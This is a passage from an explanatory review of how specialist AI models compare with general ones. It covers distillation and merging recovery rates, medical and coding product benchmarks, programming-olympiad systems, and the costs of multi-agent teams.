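| Average | 70.10 | 73.67 | 73.57 | 97% |

The combined model scores only about 0.1 points below the specialists on average. The specialists' average is calculated as if every question reached the right specialist, but real routers send some questions to the wrong one, so one combined model could well do better in practice than six separate ones.

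Liang and colleagues summarise the result as a recovery rate, the share of the specialists' average gain over the starting model that the combined model keeps:

*recovery rate = (combined − starting) ÷ (specialists − starting)*

Calculated from unrounded averages, the combined model kept 97.0% of the gain. That figure depends a good deal on perception, where the combined model beat its specialist by 1.27 points. It trailed the specialists in the other five skills, keeping 90% of the gain across them. The loss in those five was still small, about 0.4 points per skill.

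Simpler methods did far worse with the same specialists. Copying the specialists' correct answers recovered 10.7% of the gain, averaging the parameters recovered 24.1%, and plain multi-teacher distillation recovered 30.0%. Plain distillation also made the model worse than the starting model at business tasks with tools. The strongest earlier method recovered 79.8%.

Liang and colleagues made four main changes to the plain method. Together with some smaller changes, they raised the recovery rate to 91.3%, before a final stage of refinement. The group also tested what happened when they left each one out:

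| Change to the plain method | Recovery rate without it |
|---|---|
| Start from an average of the starting model and all the specialists | 71.4% |
| Train on questions that the specialist gets right and the starting model gets wrong | 77.4% |
| Give every specialist equal weight, however long its answers are | 60.7% |
| Add a frozen copy of the averaged model as another teacher, to limit how far the student moves | 60.8% |

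Equal weighting matters because the plain method averages the loss over all tokens, so subjects with long answers dominate. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, instruction following accounted for 20% of the questions but only 1% of the tokens, because its answers averaged about 400 tokens, compared with about 10,500 in mathematics and programming. Rebalancing the tokens raised the average score by 1.2 points, almost entirely through better instruction following. Two further changes, combined with larger batches, increased the recovery rate from 35.6% to 83.4%.

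Gao and colleagues also tested whether the teacher models disagreed with each other. All three scored the same text, and they disagreed strongly on only 0.6% of tokens, meaning that one teacher assigned the token at least 2.7 times the probability that another did. Removing the most disputed tokens from training lowered the score slightly. As with Kang's alloys, poor balance between the subjects explains more of the loss than conflict does.

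In the refinement stage, Liang and colleagues tried to improve the model's general reasoning, which still lagged well behind the specialist's. They averaged that specialist into the model again and trained for ten more updates. General reasoning rose by 2.1 points, but business understanding and domain reasoning, where the model had narrowly beaten its specialists before refinement, each fell by almost a point. The average improved, but some competition between skills evidently remained.

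### Specialists that have drifted

Liang and colleagues argue that earlier studies made combining specialists look easier than it is, because most of the specialists in those studies had changed little from the starting model. Specialists trained by reinforcement learning alone tend to stay close to that model, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that supervised training moves the parameters much further. Task arithmetic recovered 71.7% of the specialists' gain in Gao and colleagues' study, which used reinforcement learning alone, but only 37.1% in Liang and colleagues' study, where the specialists also had large-scale supervised training.

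Drift is a problem for averaging because a model partway between two good models may not be good. Liang and colleagues tested this by moving the parameters gradually from the starting model to each specialist. Business understanding improved mostly early in the move, and averaging preserved 74% of the gain. General reasoning improved little or got worse until the parameters were close to the specialist's. Averaging moves the parameters only a seventh of the way, so the averaged model lost that skill and scored below the starting model.

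Drift causes a different problem for distillation. The specialist has to score text that the student wrote, and if the two models write very differently, the specialist favors tokens that the student is very unlikely to choose. Liang and colleagues measure this by counting how many of their 32 most likely next tokens the two models share. At the start, the student shared 86% of these tokens with the perception specialist but only 69% with the general reasoning specialist, whose skill proved the hardest to transfer. Averaging raised the overlap with every specialist by between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, which made the averaged model a good starting point for distillation even though it performed poorly itself.

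Overlap doesn't explain everything, however. Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five specialists made from a public 4-billion-parameter model. The average overlap was 73%, compared with 78% before, yet plain distillation recovered 71% of the gain instead of 30%. One reason is that these specialists had improved by 27 points on average, while the six earlier ones had improved by less than 4. Plain distillation left a larger gap in the second experiment (7.8 points, compared with 2.5), but that gap was a smaller share of the gain. Recovery rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

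The second experiment also shows that an average can hide weaker results on individual skills. The full method recovered 97.5% of the gain, but nearly half of the total gain came from one skill, using tools in a simulated telecoms support task. The starting model scored 5.3 on that task, the specialist 66.7 and the combined model 69.3. On medical exam questions, the combined model scored 77.3 and the specialist 80.7, so the combined model kept only 70% of the gain. A hospital choosing between the combined model and the medical specialist would care about that 3.4-point difference, not the telecoms score.

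### Beating the teachers, and losing a skill

A combined model can also beat its specialists by a wide margin. Park and colleagues used four specialists, one for each of their puzzles, to help train a single model, which averaged 58.8, compared with 44.7 for the specialists. But the combined model had 8 billion parameters, while the specialists had 4 billion. It also received rewards for correct answers, and joint training with those rewards but without the specialists averaged 47.7.

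Their method, on-policy reverse distillation, doesn't ask the student to match the specialists. It compares each specialist before and after its own training to find the direction, d, in which that training shifted its preferences at each token. The student computes its own gradient, g, from the rewards, and the method enlarges the part of g that lies along d:

*new gradient = g + λ(d·g)d*

With λ = 0.5, g = (2, 1) and d = (1, 0), the new gradient is (3, 1). If g were (−2, 1), the new gradient would be (−3, 1), so the method also strengthens steps away from the teacher when the rewards support them, though less strongly early in training. The teacher affects how fast the student learns but doesn't set a target for the student. Plain distillation from the same specialists averaged 43.1, slightly below the specialists themselves, even though the student was twice their size.

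A fairer comparison is between the combined model and specialists of the same size. Park and colleagues used the same method and the same small teachers to train separate 8-billion-parameter models on each puzzle, which averaged 55.2. The combined model scored 3.6 points higher overall, even though the specialists were trained on each puzzle about twice as much. It was 2.5 points worse at manipulating strings of text.

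Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, found a less even result. They merged the three specialists that Gao and colleagues had released, using task arithmetic, and then trained the merged model by distillation. Their method estimates how much better each teacher still is than the student, and gives more weight to subjects where the student is behind or getting worse. Distillation raised the merged model's score by 1.5 points in mathematics and 1.8 in instruction following, but lowered it by 1.1 in programming, even though programming had received the largest share of the training weight, about 40%.

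Yang and colleagues list interference between subjects and the quality of the teacher's guidance as possible causes. Poor guidance seems likely, because the merged model began at 23.3 in programming, above its specialist teacher's 22.6, and ended at 22.2. A student that imitates a weaker teacher will probably get worse. Yang and colleagues also stress that a student can write differently from its teacher while being just as good, in which case it may have nothing left to learn from the teacher.

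Yang and colleagues' overall gain from distillation was only 0.7 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the tests. The same three specialists averaged 32.4 on the same six benchmarks in Gao and colleagues' paper, but 31.1 in Yang and colleagues' paper. Gao and colleagues' combined model trailed the specialists while Yang and colleagues' model beat them, but differences in testing could account for much of that contrast.

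Averaging can be enough when the specialists' parameters have stayed close together. Hauzenberger and colleagues converted existing language models to a design called xLSTM, which needs less memory for long texts. For each original model, they trained four converted specialists, in mathematics, science, programming and conversation, on about 5 billion tokens each, then took a weighted average of their parameters. The merged models kept almost all of the specialists' ability in mathematics and programming. The one made from Meta's Llama also followed instructions better than the conversation specialist did, a case of positive transfer. Performance in science fell in both of the model families they tested.

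Hauzenberger and colleagues conclude that training specialists separately and merging them increases the share of benchmarks on which a converted model matches the original. But all four specialists were imitating the same general model, so their skills had already existed together in one set of parameters. Recombining them is probably easier than combining skills that no single model has had. Training the specialists separately also lets a developer improve one and merge again without retraining the others.

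### What the scores leave out

The final steps of consolidation take little compute. Liang and colleagues needed 585 graphics-processor hours to combine their six specialists, or about 18 hours on 32 processors. But this excludes the supervised training and reinforcement learning needed to produce the specialists first. A full comparison would give a jointly trained model as much compute as training and combining the specialists took. The scores above show that a combined model can nearly match its specialists, but not that combining specialists is the most compute-efficient way to get a good generalist.

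The recovery rate also depends on which tests are included. Liang and colleagues measured four of their six skills only on the company's private benchmarks, so outsiders can't judge how demanding those tests are. Even with public benchmarks, an overall score can hide losses on individual tests. In general reasoning, the combined model was only 0.3 points behind its specialist overall, but it was 2.4 points behind on olympiad mathematics and made up most of that difference on other tests.

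A skill that has no specialist doesn't count towards the recovery rate, so a model could get much worse at translation, for example, and still score 97%. Liang and colleagues' starting model had already lost some general ability. It was a public Qwen model with extra training, which had raised its score on business tasks with tools from 54 to 73 but lowered its general reasoning score from 77.1 to 75.3. Their frozen teacher gives limited protection against such losses, because its questions come from the same six fields. They note that NVIDIA used an earlier version of the student as the teacher for areas no specialist covered when it trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model.

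All these distillation methods give each training question one teacher, even if the question spans several fields, such as law and medicine. A combined model might answer such a question better than either specialist because it has learned from both, but testing each skill separately can't show whether it does.

Combining specialists may also get harder as their number grows. Liang and colleagues have used their method internally with dozens of specialists, and found that training long enough to teach the slowest skills becomes expensive. Spending less time on skills that have stopped improving would save money, but they have not yet found a reliable way to tell when a skill's teacher is no longer needed.

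## Specialist products against frontier general models

In an experiment, researchers can build a specialist and a generalist from the same model and give them the same tests. Commercial products, however, differ in size, age, tools and price. Comparing them shows a buyer which one works better, but breadth is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

### Medicine

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two specialist medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The test had 1,000 items from MedQA, which covers medical knowledge, and HealthBench, which measures how well answers meet clinicians' standards. The general models consistently did better than the clinical tools, and GPT-5 did best. The clinical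 tools did worse on completeness, communication, awareness of context and reasoning about safety.

The group published a revised study on June 12, 2026, with newer general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). According to Spichak, it used 500 questions from the same two benchmarks, and a panel of three AI models graded the answers. Peer reviewers objected that general models train on the answers to public benchmark questions, which could bias AI graders towards other general models.

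In response, the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians, chosen at random from a group of twelve, assessed each answer without knowing which system had written it. They ranked the answers on clinical correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. The general models again ranked above the specialist products.

Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, found this part of the study the most compelling. But Ghassemi thinks an overall ranking favours general models because they are more fluent and conversational. Clarity and completeness were two of the four criteria. A ranking also shows which answer physicians preferred, but not how often the other one was wrong.

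Both companies objected. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and said the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. The researchers had published their grading rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set. OpenEvidence asked the journal, *Nature Medicine*, to retract the paper, citing benchmark contamination and alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its model to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, a co-author, replied that the group stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal required.

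The contamination objection is a good reason to discount the benchmark scores, but it applies much less to the physicians' questions. Any conflict of interest could hardly have influenced physicians who didn't know whose answers they were reading, but it could have influenced the choice of questions, so it matters that outsiders can't see them all.

A later preprint with a similar design found that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models. None of its authors worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers. Those physicians were also blinded, but the same worry about the choice of questions applies. Here, the company's involvement is not in dispute.

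All three studies compared the best available products without controlling for differences such as model size, so even if the general models are better, a specialist of the same size might still beat them. Doctors may also value things that a ranking of answers doesn't measure. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, says that OpenEvidence gives better answers than general models, partly because its layout suits clinicians and it provides references. Ghassemi sees too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

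The independent evidence so far tends to favour general models on open-ended clinical questions. It gives little reason to think a hospital would lose accuracy by choosing a general product, but the studies are too few and too disputed to show that a general product would be more accurate.

### A coding specialist and its base model

Coding allows a closer comparison because Cursor has published results for both its specialist model, Composer 2, and Kimi K2.5, the general model Cursor started from. The two have the same design and number of parameters.

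Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained the model further on code, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated sessions that closely matched Cursor's product. The reward fell as the model used more tokens and tool calls, steeply at first and then more gently. This taught the model to handle easy requests quickly but still spend time on hard ones.

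A coding model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools. Where the table shows two figures, the first comes from Cursor's harness and the second from the model's own developer:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 (specialist) | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (its base model) | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
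| GPT-5.4 (general) | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

Specialised training raised Composer 2's score on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, 25.3 points above that of its base model, Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test that consists mostly of fixing isolated bugs, the gain was 8.6 points over Kimi K2.5's score in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points over the score Kimi K2.5's developer reported. So some of Composer 2's gain seems to be skill with Cursor's particular tools, which is useful to Cursor's customers but much narrower than general programming skill.

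Cursor has sensible reasons for preferring its own test, CursorBench. Public benchmarks often leak into training data, and their tasks are small. The typical CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench, and its description is much shorter. But the tasks come from the work of Cursor's own engineers, and Cursor chose Composer 2's base model partly by how well it predicted the company's internal code, so the test somewhat favors Composer 2.

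Cursor concludes that specialised training can produce models that are both more accurate and more cost-effective than general ones. Its results support the cost claim better than the accuracy claim, since GPT-5.4 beat Composer 2 on all three tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Composer 2 on CursorBench, at 58.2, but above it on SWE-bench Multilingual, at 75.8.

### Composer 2.5 against its rivals

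In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, made from the same base model, Kimi K2.5, with much more training. Cursor did about 85% of the total training computation, and Kimi K2.5's developer did the rest. The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many artificial training tasks as before.

On CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, close to Claude Opus 4.7 (64.8%) and GPT-5.5 (64.3%) at their maximum reasoning settings. It beat both at their default settings, according to Cursor's *Composer* page. But on Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 led 82.7% to 69.3%.

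An independent test gave a similar picture. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026) compared coding agents on an index that averages three benchmarks, and also measured the cost of a task:

| Agent | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 66 | $4.10 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 65 | $4.82 |
| Composer 2.5, fast version | 62 | $0.44 |
| Composer 2.5, standard version | 62 | $0.07 |

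The general models scored 3 or 4 points higher and cost roughly 10 to 60 times as much. Much of the extra cost came from long reasoning rather than breadth, since comparable agents at medium effort cost $1.24 to $2.21 per task. Price is also only a rough guide to the computation used. Cursor charges six times as much for a fast version of the same model that runs about 30% faster than the standard one.

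The index gain also makes Composer's improvement look broader than it was. Composer 2.5 scored 14 points higher than Composer 2, which had scored 48. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark of difficult software tasks, where the score rose from 12% to 47%. The other two scores rose by only 2 and 3 points. Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark with the large gain from its index a month later, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. On the remaining two, Composer 2 would have averaged 66.5 and Composer 2.5 69.

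The harness also affects this comparison. Artificial Analysis ran Composer in Cursor's software, but ran the top versions of Claude and GPT in Claude Code and Codex, their own developers' coding tools. When the general models ran in Cursor's software, Composer 2.5 beat them. Composer is available only in Cursor, so nobody outside the company can test it with other tools.

### How the price advantage disappeared

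In July 2026, Cursor's public leaderboard listed Composer 2.5 at 56.1% on CursorBench 3.2, at $0.44 per task. Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort got the same score for $2.81, or 6.4 times as much. It used about twice as many tokens, so the rest of the difference came mainly from a higher price per token. The cheapest general model that scored at least as well as Composer was GPT-5.6 Luna, which got 56.8% for $0.82. Matching Composer's score with a general model therefore cost about 1.9 times as much.

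By November the comparison had reversed in favor of the general model. On version 4.0 of the benchmark, which added longer and harder problems, Cursor listed Composer 2.5 at 27.7% and $0.68 per task. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small general model, scored 30.9% at its lowest effort setting and cost $0.08 per task, less than an eighth as much.

The harder test doesn't explain this. Composer's score fell by 28 points between the two versions, but GPT-5.6 Luna's fell by 27, so Composer kept its place among the models it had already been compared with. However, general models released after Composer 2.5 were better value, and existing ones had become cheaper. Luna cost nearly twice as much per task as Composer in July but only about a third as much in November, at $0.25, even though it used more tokens than before. Cursor mentions adjusted prices for Luna in its leaderboard notes.

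General models now score highest but cost far more than Composer. In December, Cursor's leaderboard for CursorBench 4.1 listed Gemini 4 Neon first, at 65.4% and $10.67 per task, and no longer listed Composer. These figures all come from Cursor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, takes its CursorBench results from the same leaderboard rather than running the test itself. In an outside test of coding agents on web development, the makers of the web framework Next.js also rank Composer 2.5 below newer general models, in fourteenth place.

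So a specialist can offer much better value than its general rivals when it comes out, then lose that advantage within six months. Cursor could presumably regain some of it by training a new Composer from a newer base model, but as of December 2026, Composer 2.5 is still the latest version.

### Cursor's broader model

Cursor has itself moved towards more general models. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, which it trained with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. It was the first model Cursor had built for more than software engineering. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a training mix that was "deliberately broader" than Composer 2.5's and included scientific problems, research papers and other office work.

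Grok 4.5 is evidently good at coding despite its breadth. On CursorBench 3.2 it scored 66.7% at high effort, more than 10 points above Composer 2.5, though it cost $1.51 per task instead of $0.44. But Cursor says the two models differ in size, and it had accidentally trained Grok 4.5 on an earlier copy of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on that test. A company's results on its own benchmark call for caution, even when the company is open about such problems.

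Cursor said it would also keep releasing models of Composer's size. At the end of November, it renamed its whole product Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

A later version shows how uneven general models can be. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* page, Grok 4.7 scores 19.6% on a test of legal work, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 6.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.5%. On a test of clinical reasoning, Grok 4.7 scores 56.7%, below the other two models' 62.1% and 60.5%. A law firm that compared a legal specialist with only one of these models could reach quite different conclusions about the disadvantage of generality, depending on the model.

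### A programming olympiad, 2024

Programming contests have produced some of the best-documented specialist systems. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives contestants six problems worth 100 points each, with partial credit for solving simpler versions called subtasks. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

OpenAI built a specialist, o1-ioi, for the 2024 contest by giving its general reasoning model o1 further reinforcement learning on programming problems. Its engineers also designed a procedure for choosing what to submit. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, ran them on test inputs it had also written, and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted programs from the best ones. This earned 213 points, close to the middle of the human field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned 156.

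OpenAI later tested its next general model, o3, on the same problems. The model wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. With this much simpler procedure, it scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

Ratings on Codeforces, a contest website, show where the specialist's strength had come from. The figures are from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025):

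| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1673 |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| Full o1-ioi system | 2214 |
| o3 (general, newer) | 2724 |

The specialist's rating was 541 points higher than o1's. Extra training accounted for 134 of those points, and rules for choosing among programs accounted for the other 407. Engineers could have used similar rules with a general model without changing its parameters, so most of the lead had little to do with what the model gave up learning to specialise.

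OpenAI also found that o3 had learned to do part of this work itself. On some problems, it wrote both a fast program and a slow but simple one, then checked that their answers agreed.

o3's win doesn't show that breadth is free. OpenAI trained it with much more computation than o1, and the version that took the olympiad test had also trained on more recent data. The specialist beat the general model of its own generation and lost to the next one. If OpenAI had spent as much on a specialist version of o3, that version might well have won.

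### The olympiad in 2026

NVIDIA entered a specialist system in the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), unofficially but under the same time limits and submission rules as the human contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human and a gold medal threshold of 361.12. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) write that they believe it was the first AI system to beat the top human on an IOI problem set.

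They made two specialists from NVIDIA's general Nemotron models, a small one called Nano-CC and a large one called Ultra-CC. Both learned from worked answers to contest problems that a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had written, and Nano-CC then had reinforcement learning as well. The table gives the average result of a single attempt on three sets of contest problems:

| Model | Total parameters (active) | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
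|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-CC (specialist) | 30 billion (3 billion) | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (general) | 30 billion (3 billion) | 37.2% | 42.0% | 45.6% |
| Ultra-CC (specialist) | 550 billion (55 billion) | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (general) | 550 billion (55 billion) | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| GLM-5.2 (general) | n/a | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

At equal size, the generalist clearly performs worse than the specialist. Nano-CC, which specializes in contest programming, beat Nemotron-Cascade 2, which was trained on several subjects, by 9 to 26 points. It also came close to the general Nemotron 3 Ultra, and beat it on the IOI problems, while using about an eighteenth as many parameters per token. For someone who needs only contest programs, the small specialist is far more efficient.

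The gap between the two large models is smaller, at 2 to 5 points. Breadth may hurt larger models less, as Cui and colleagues found with embedding models. But the gap could also be smaller because Ultra-CC had less specialised training than Nano-CC and no reinforcement learning on code.

When nothing is held equal, the ranking changes. GLM-5.2, a general model, scored highest on IOI 2025 and LiveCodeBench Pro, well ahead of both specialists. Ficek and colleagues therefore used it as the teacher for the version of Ultra-CC they entered in the contest. Learning from GLM-5.2 raised Ultra-CC's score on IOI 2025 from 50.7% to 59.4%, still below the teacher's 66.0%. They then compressed Ultra-CC, which let it write programs 3.7 times as fast but lowered its score to 52.8%.

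The system that beat every human contestant used a model that was worse than its general teacher on a single attempt. The system made up for this by making many attempts. In each of five rounds, it wrote hundreds of programs for a problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to guide the next round. A similar procedure had raised an earlier version of Ultra-CC from 304 points to 502 on the 2025 problems. During the contest, NVIDIA used up to 760 graphics processors.

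Ficek and colleagues also made changes specifically for the 2026 contest, such as writing 1,000 programs per problem in the final round instead of 200. Five later runs of their standard procedure averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The contest score falls within that range, so the changes may have added little.

NVIDIA's contest results don't include a general model using the same procedure. GLM-5.2's answers are about as long as Ultra-CC's and more often correct, so it might have scored just as well if NVIDIA could have run it as fast. As with o1-ioi, much of the system's success came from the software around the model, and that software doesn't require a specialist model.

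### Proteins, weather and chess

All the specialists discussed so far are language models that compete with other language models at reading and writing. Specialists have a stronger natural advantage in work that doesn't involve reading or writing.

AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. GraphCast, a weather model Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes values such as temperature and wind at about a million points around the globe and predicts them six hours ahead. It repeats this step until it has a ten-day forecast. A language model would have to write such a forecast as a very long string of tokens, and training on text would have given it little practice at predicting the numbers accurately. The designers of a specialist model can instead build the structure of the data into it.

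In chess, specialist systems also have the advantage of exact search. The rules determine every legal move, so a program can work out what follows from each one without guessing. Engines such as Stockfish examine millions of positions per second, using a small network that needs very little computation to evaluate each one. A large language model needs billions of operations to produce a single token, so it can't examine nearly as many positions for the same money.

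These advantages come from suitable data formats, search and low compute requirements. They don't show that a large model lacks the capacity to learn about proteins or chess alongside everything else. A general agent can also run a chess engine or a weather model as a tool.

### Games and robots

DeepMind's Gato, introduced in 2022, was an early test of whether one model could replace many specialists. It had about 1.2 billion parameters and could play Atari games, describe images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. It turned all its data, including button presses and joint movements, into tokens, and learned to predict the next one. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, and it reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them.

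Gato showed that one set of parameters could score at least half as well as an expert on hundreds of tasks, though that is a low standard. It learned most of its control tasks by imitating specialist agents that had each mastered one of them, so those specialists had to be trained first.

ScaleZero, a 2025 agent from Pu and colleagues, is a better test because it learned its Atari games from its own play. It needed far more processor time than separate specialists to match their mean score. A language model can use what it has read to answer a new coding or medical question. Atari games have less in common, so a generalist that learns them from scratch has less to gain from breadth and still needs the extra computation.

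## What it costs to make several agents work together

A specialist that beats a generalist at one task can still be a poor replacement for it, because many jobs need several skills. Passing work between systems takes extra computation and time, and can introduce mistakes. This coordination overhead is minimal when a router sends a whole request to one specialist, but it matters whenever several agents share a job.

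### Two kinds of team

A multi-agent system can be a team of differently trained models or several copies of one general model with different instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) calls the first kind heterogeneous and the second homogeneous, and notes that most current systems are homogeneous. In a homogeneous team, an agent told to act as a lawyer has the same parameters and knowledge as one told to act as a doctor. Experiments with these teams can therefore measure the overhead of passing work between agents, but not what real specialists would add.

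When all the agents in a team are copies of the same model, a single agent may be able to do the team's work. In the same paper's experiments, one agent played all the roles in turn within a single conversation and did about as well as the team. It also cost less because it could reuse its earlier computations on shared text, while separate agents each had to process that text again. In a small pilot, one agent also matched a team that mixed two models, but both were general models.

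### One agent against teams of copies

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a team design and a benchmark. It tested nine general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. Teams in the main experiments had three copies of one model, plus an orchestrator in some designs.

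In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results. The agents in a decentralised team debate with one another, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and messages between agents. The table shows how two of these designs changed the single agent's success rate:

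| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (a junior analyst's questions) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
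| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% in finance means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all four designs and six benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%.

Transcripts suggest why finance and crafting had such different results. For a question about a merger, one agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

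The study's account of its token budgets isn't fully consistent. Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt. But they also report about three times as many successes per thousand tokens for single agents as for centralised teams, even though the two had almost the same overall success rate. If the teams used more tokens, the comparison overstates their performance relative to single agents.

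### Less room to think

Kim and colleagues' first explanation for the losses is that a team has to divide its budget between reasoning and messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a job has a budget of 10,000 tokens. A single agent can use all of it for reasoning, while five agents would have 2,000 each, minus whatever they used for messages.

Suppose each agent now writes a 200-token summary for the other four to read. Each summary takes 200 tokens to write and 800 to read, so the five summaries take 5,000. That leaves each agent 1,000 tokens for thinking, a tenth of what the single agent had. With ten agents, the summaries would take 20,000 tokens, twice the whole budget.

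A coordinator reduces the number of tokens used for messages. If four of the five agents each send one summary to the fifth, the messages use 1,600 tokens, leaving 1,680 for each agent. Reading a token usually costs less than writing one, so these figures somewhat overstate the cost of messages. In the real experiments, a single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3.

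Messages between agents also lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026) explain this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* with the data processing inequality, the theorem that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team, again made up of copies of one model, the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require several facts. The single agent matched or beat the teams at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

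The theorem assumes that the single agent makes full use of its material. Real models often miss things in long or cluttered texts. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with a single agent when it misses enough, because a team can filter the material or check the reasoning.

### Errors and ceilings

Mistakes can spread through a team unless something checks them. Kim and colleagues estimate from transcripts that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures measure extra work caused by failures between agents, not wrong answers. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. Still, checking seems to help. With an orchestrator, agents forgot something they had already established at a rate of 8.3%, compared with a baseline of 15.8 to 25.2%.

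The remaining explanation is that a team adds little when one agent already does well. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents usually doesn't help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule was correct for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though the test used only 20 tasks from each benchmark. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes it as a practical rule rather than a universal principle.

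They also describe this as their most robust statistical result, which seems too strong. Their model's term for a shrinking benefit from extra agents is no longer significant once they allow for similarities between results on the same benchmark. The baseline term is still significant, but it shows only that scores are higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher. A related result, that error-prone designs do relatively worse when the single agent is strong, is also still significant. But with six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of a task being easy for one agent from the effect of it being awkward to divide, and PlanCraft is both.

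### When many weak agents beat one strong one

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, offer a mathematical theory of whether to spend a fixed budget on one strong agent or many weak ones. They consider questions with two possible answers and measure an agent by its edge over guessing:

*edge = 2 × accuracy − 1*

An agent that is right 55% of the time has an edge of 0.1. The edge grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β. If β is 0.2, five times the compute multiplies the edge by 5^0.2, or about 1.38.

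The other option is to buy more agents and arrange them in a tree. Each group of *b* agents sends its votes to a node, which takes the majority and passes the result up to the next layer. For agents only slightly better than guessing, each layer multiplies the edge by about:

*α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × c)*

Here γ is the share of the edge that remains after a message, and ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, from 0 if they err independently to 1 if they always err together. The gain from a vote among independent agents is *c*, which is 1.875 for groups of five.

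If γ is 0.9 and ρ is 0.2, then α is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.875) = 1.53, and one vote raises accuracy from 55% to about 57.6%. This α is higher than the 1.38 that a single agent gets from five times the compute, so a large enough team would outperform the single agent. If ρ were 0.6, α would fall to about 1.22 and the single agent would do better. If γ also fell to 0.7, α would drop below 1, and each extra layer would bring the team's accuracy closer to that of random guessing.

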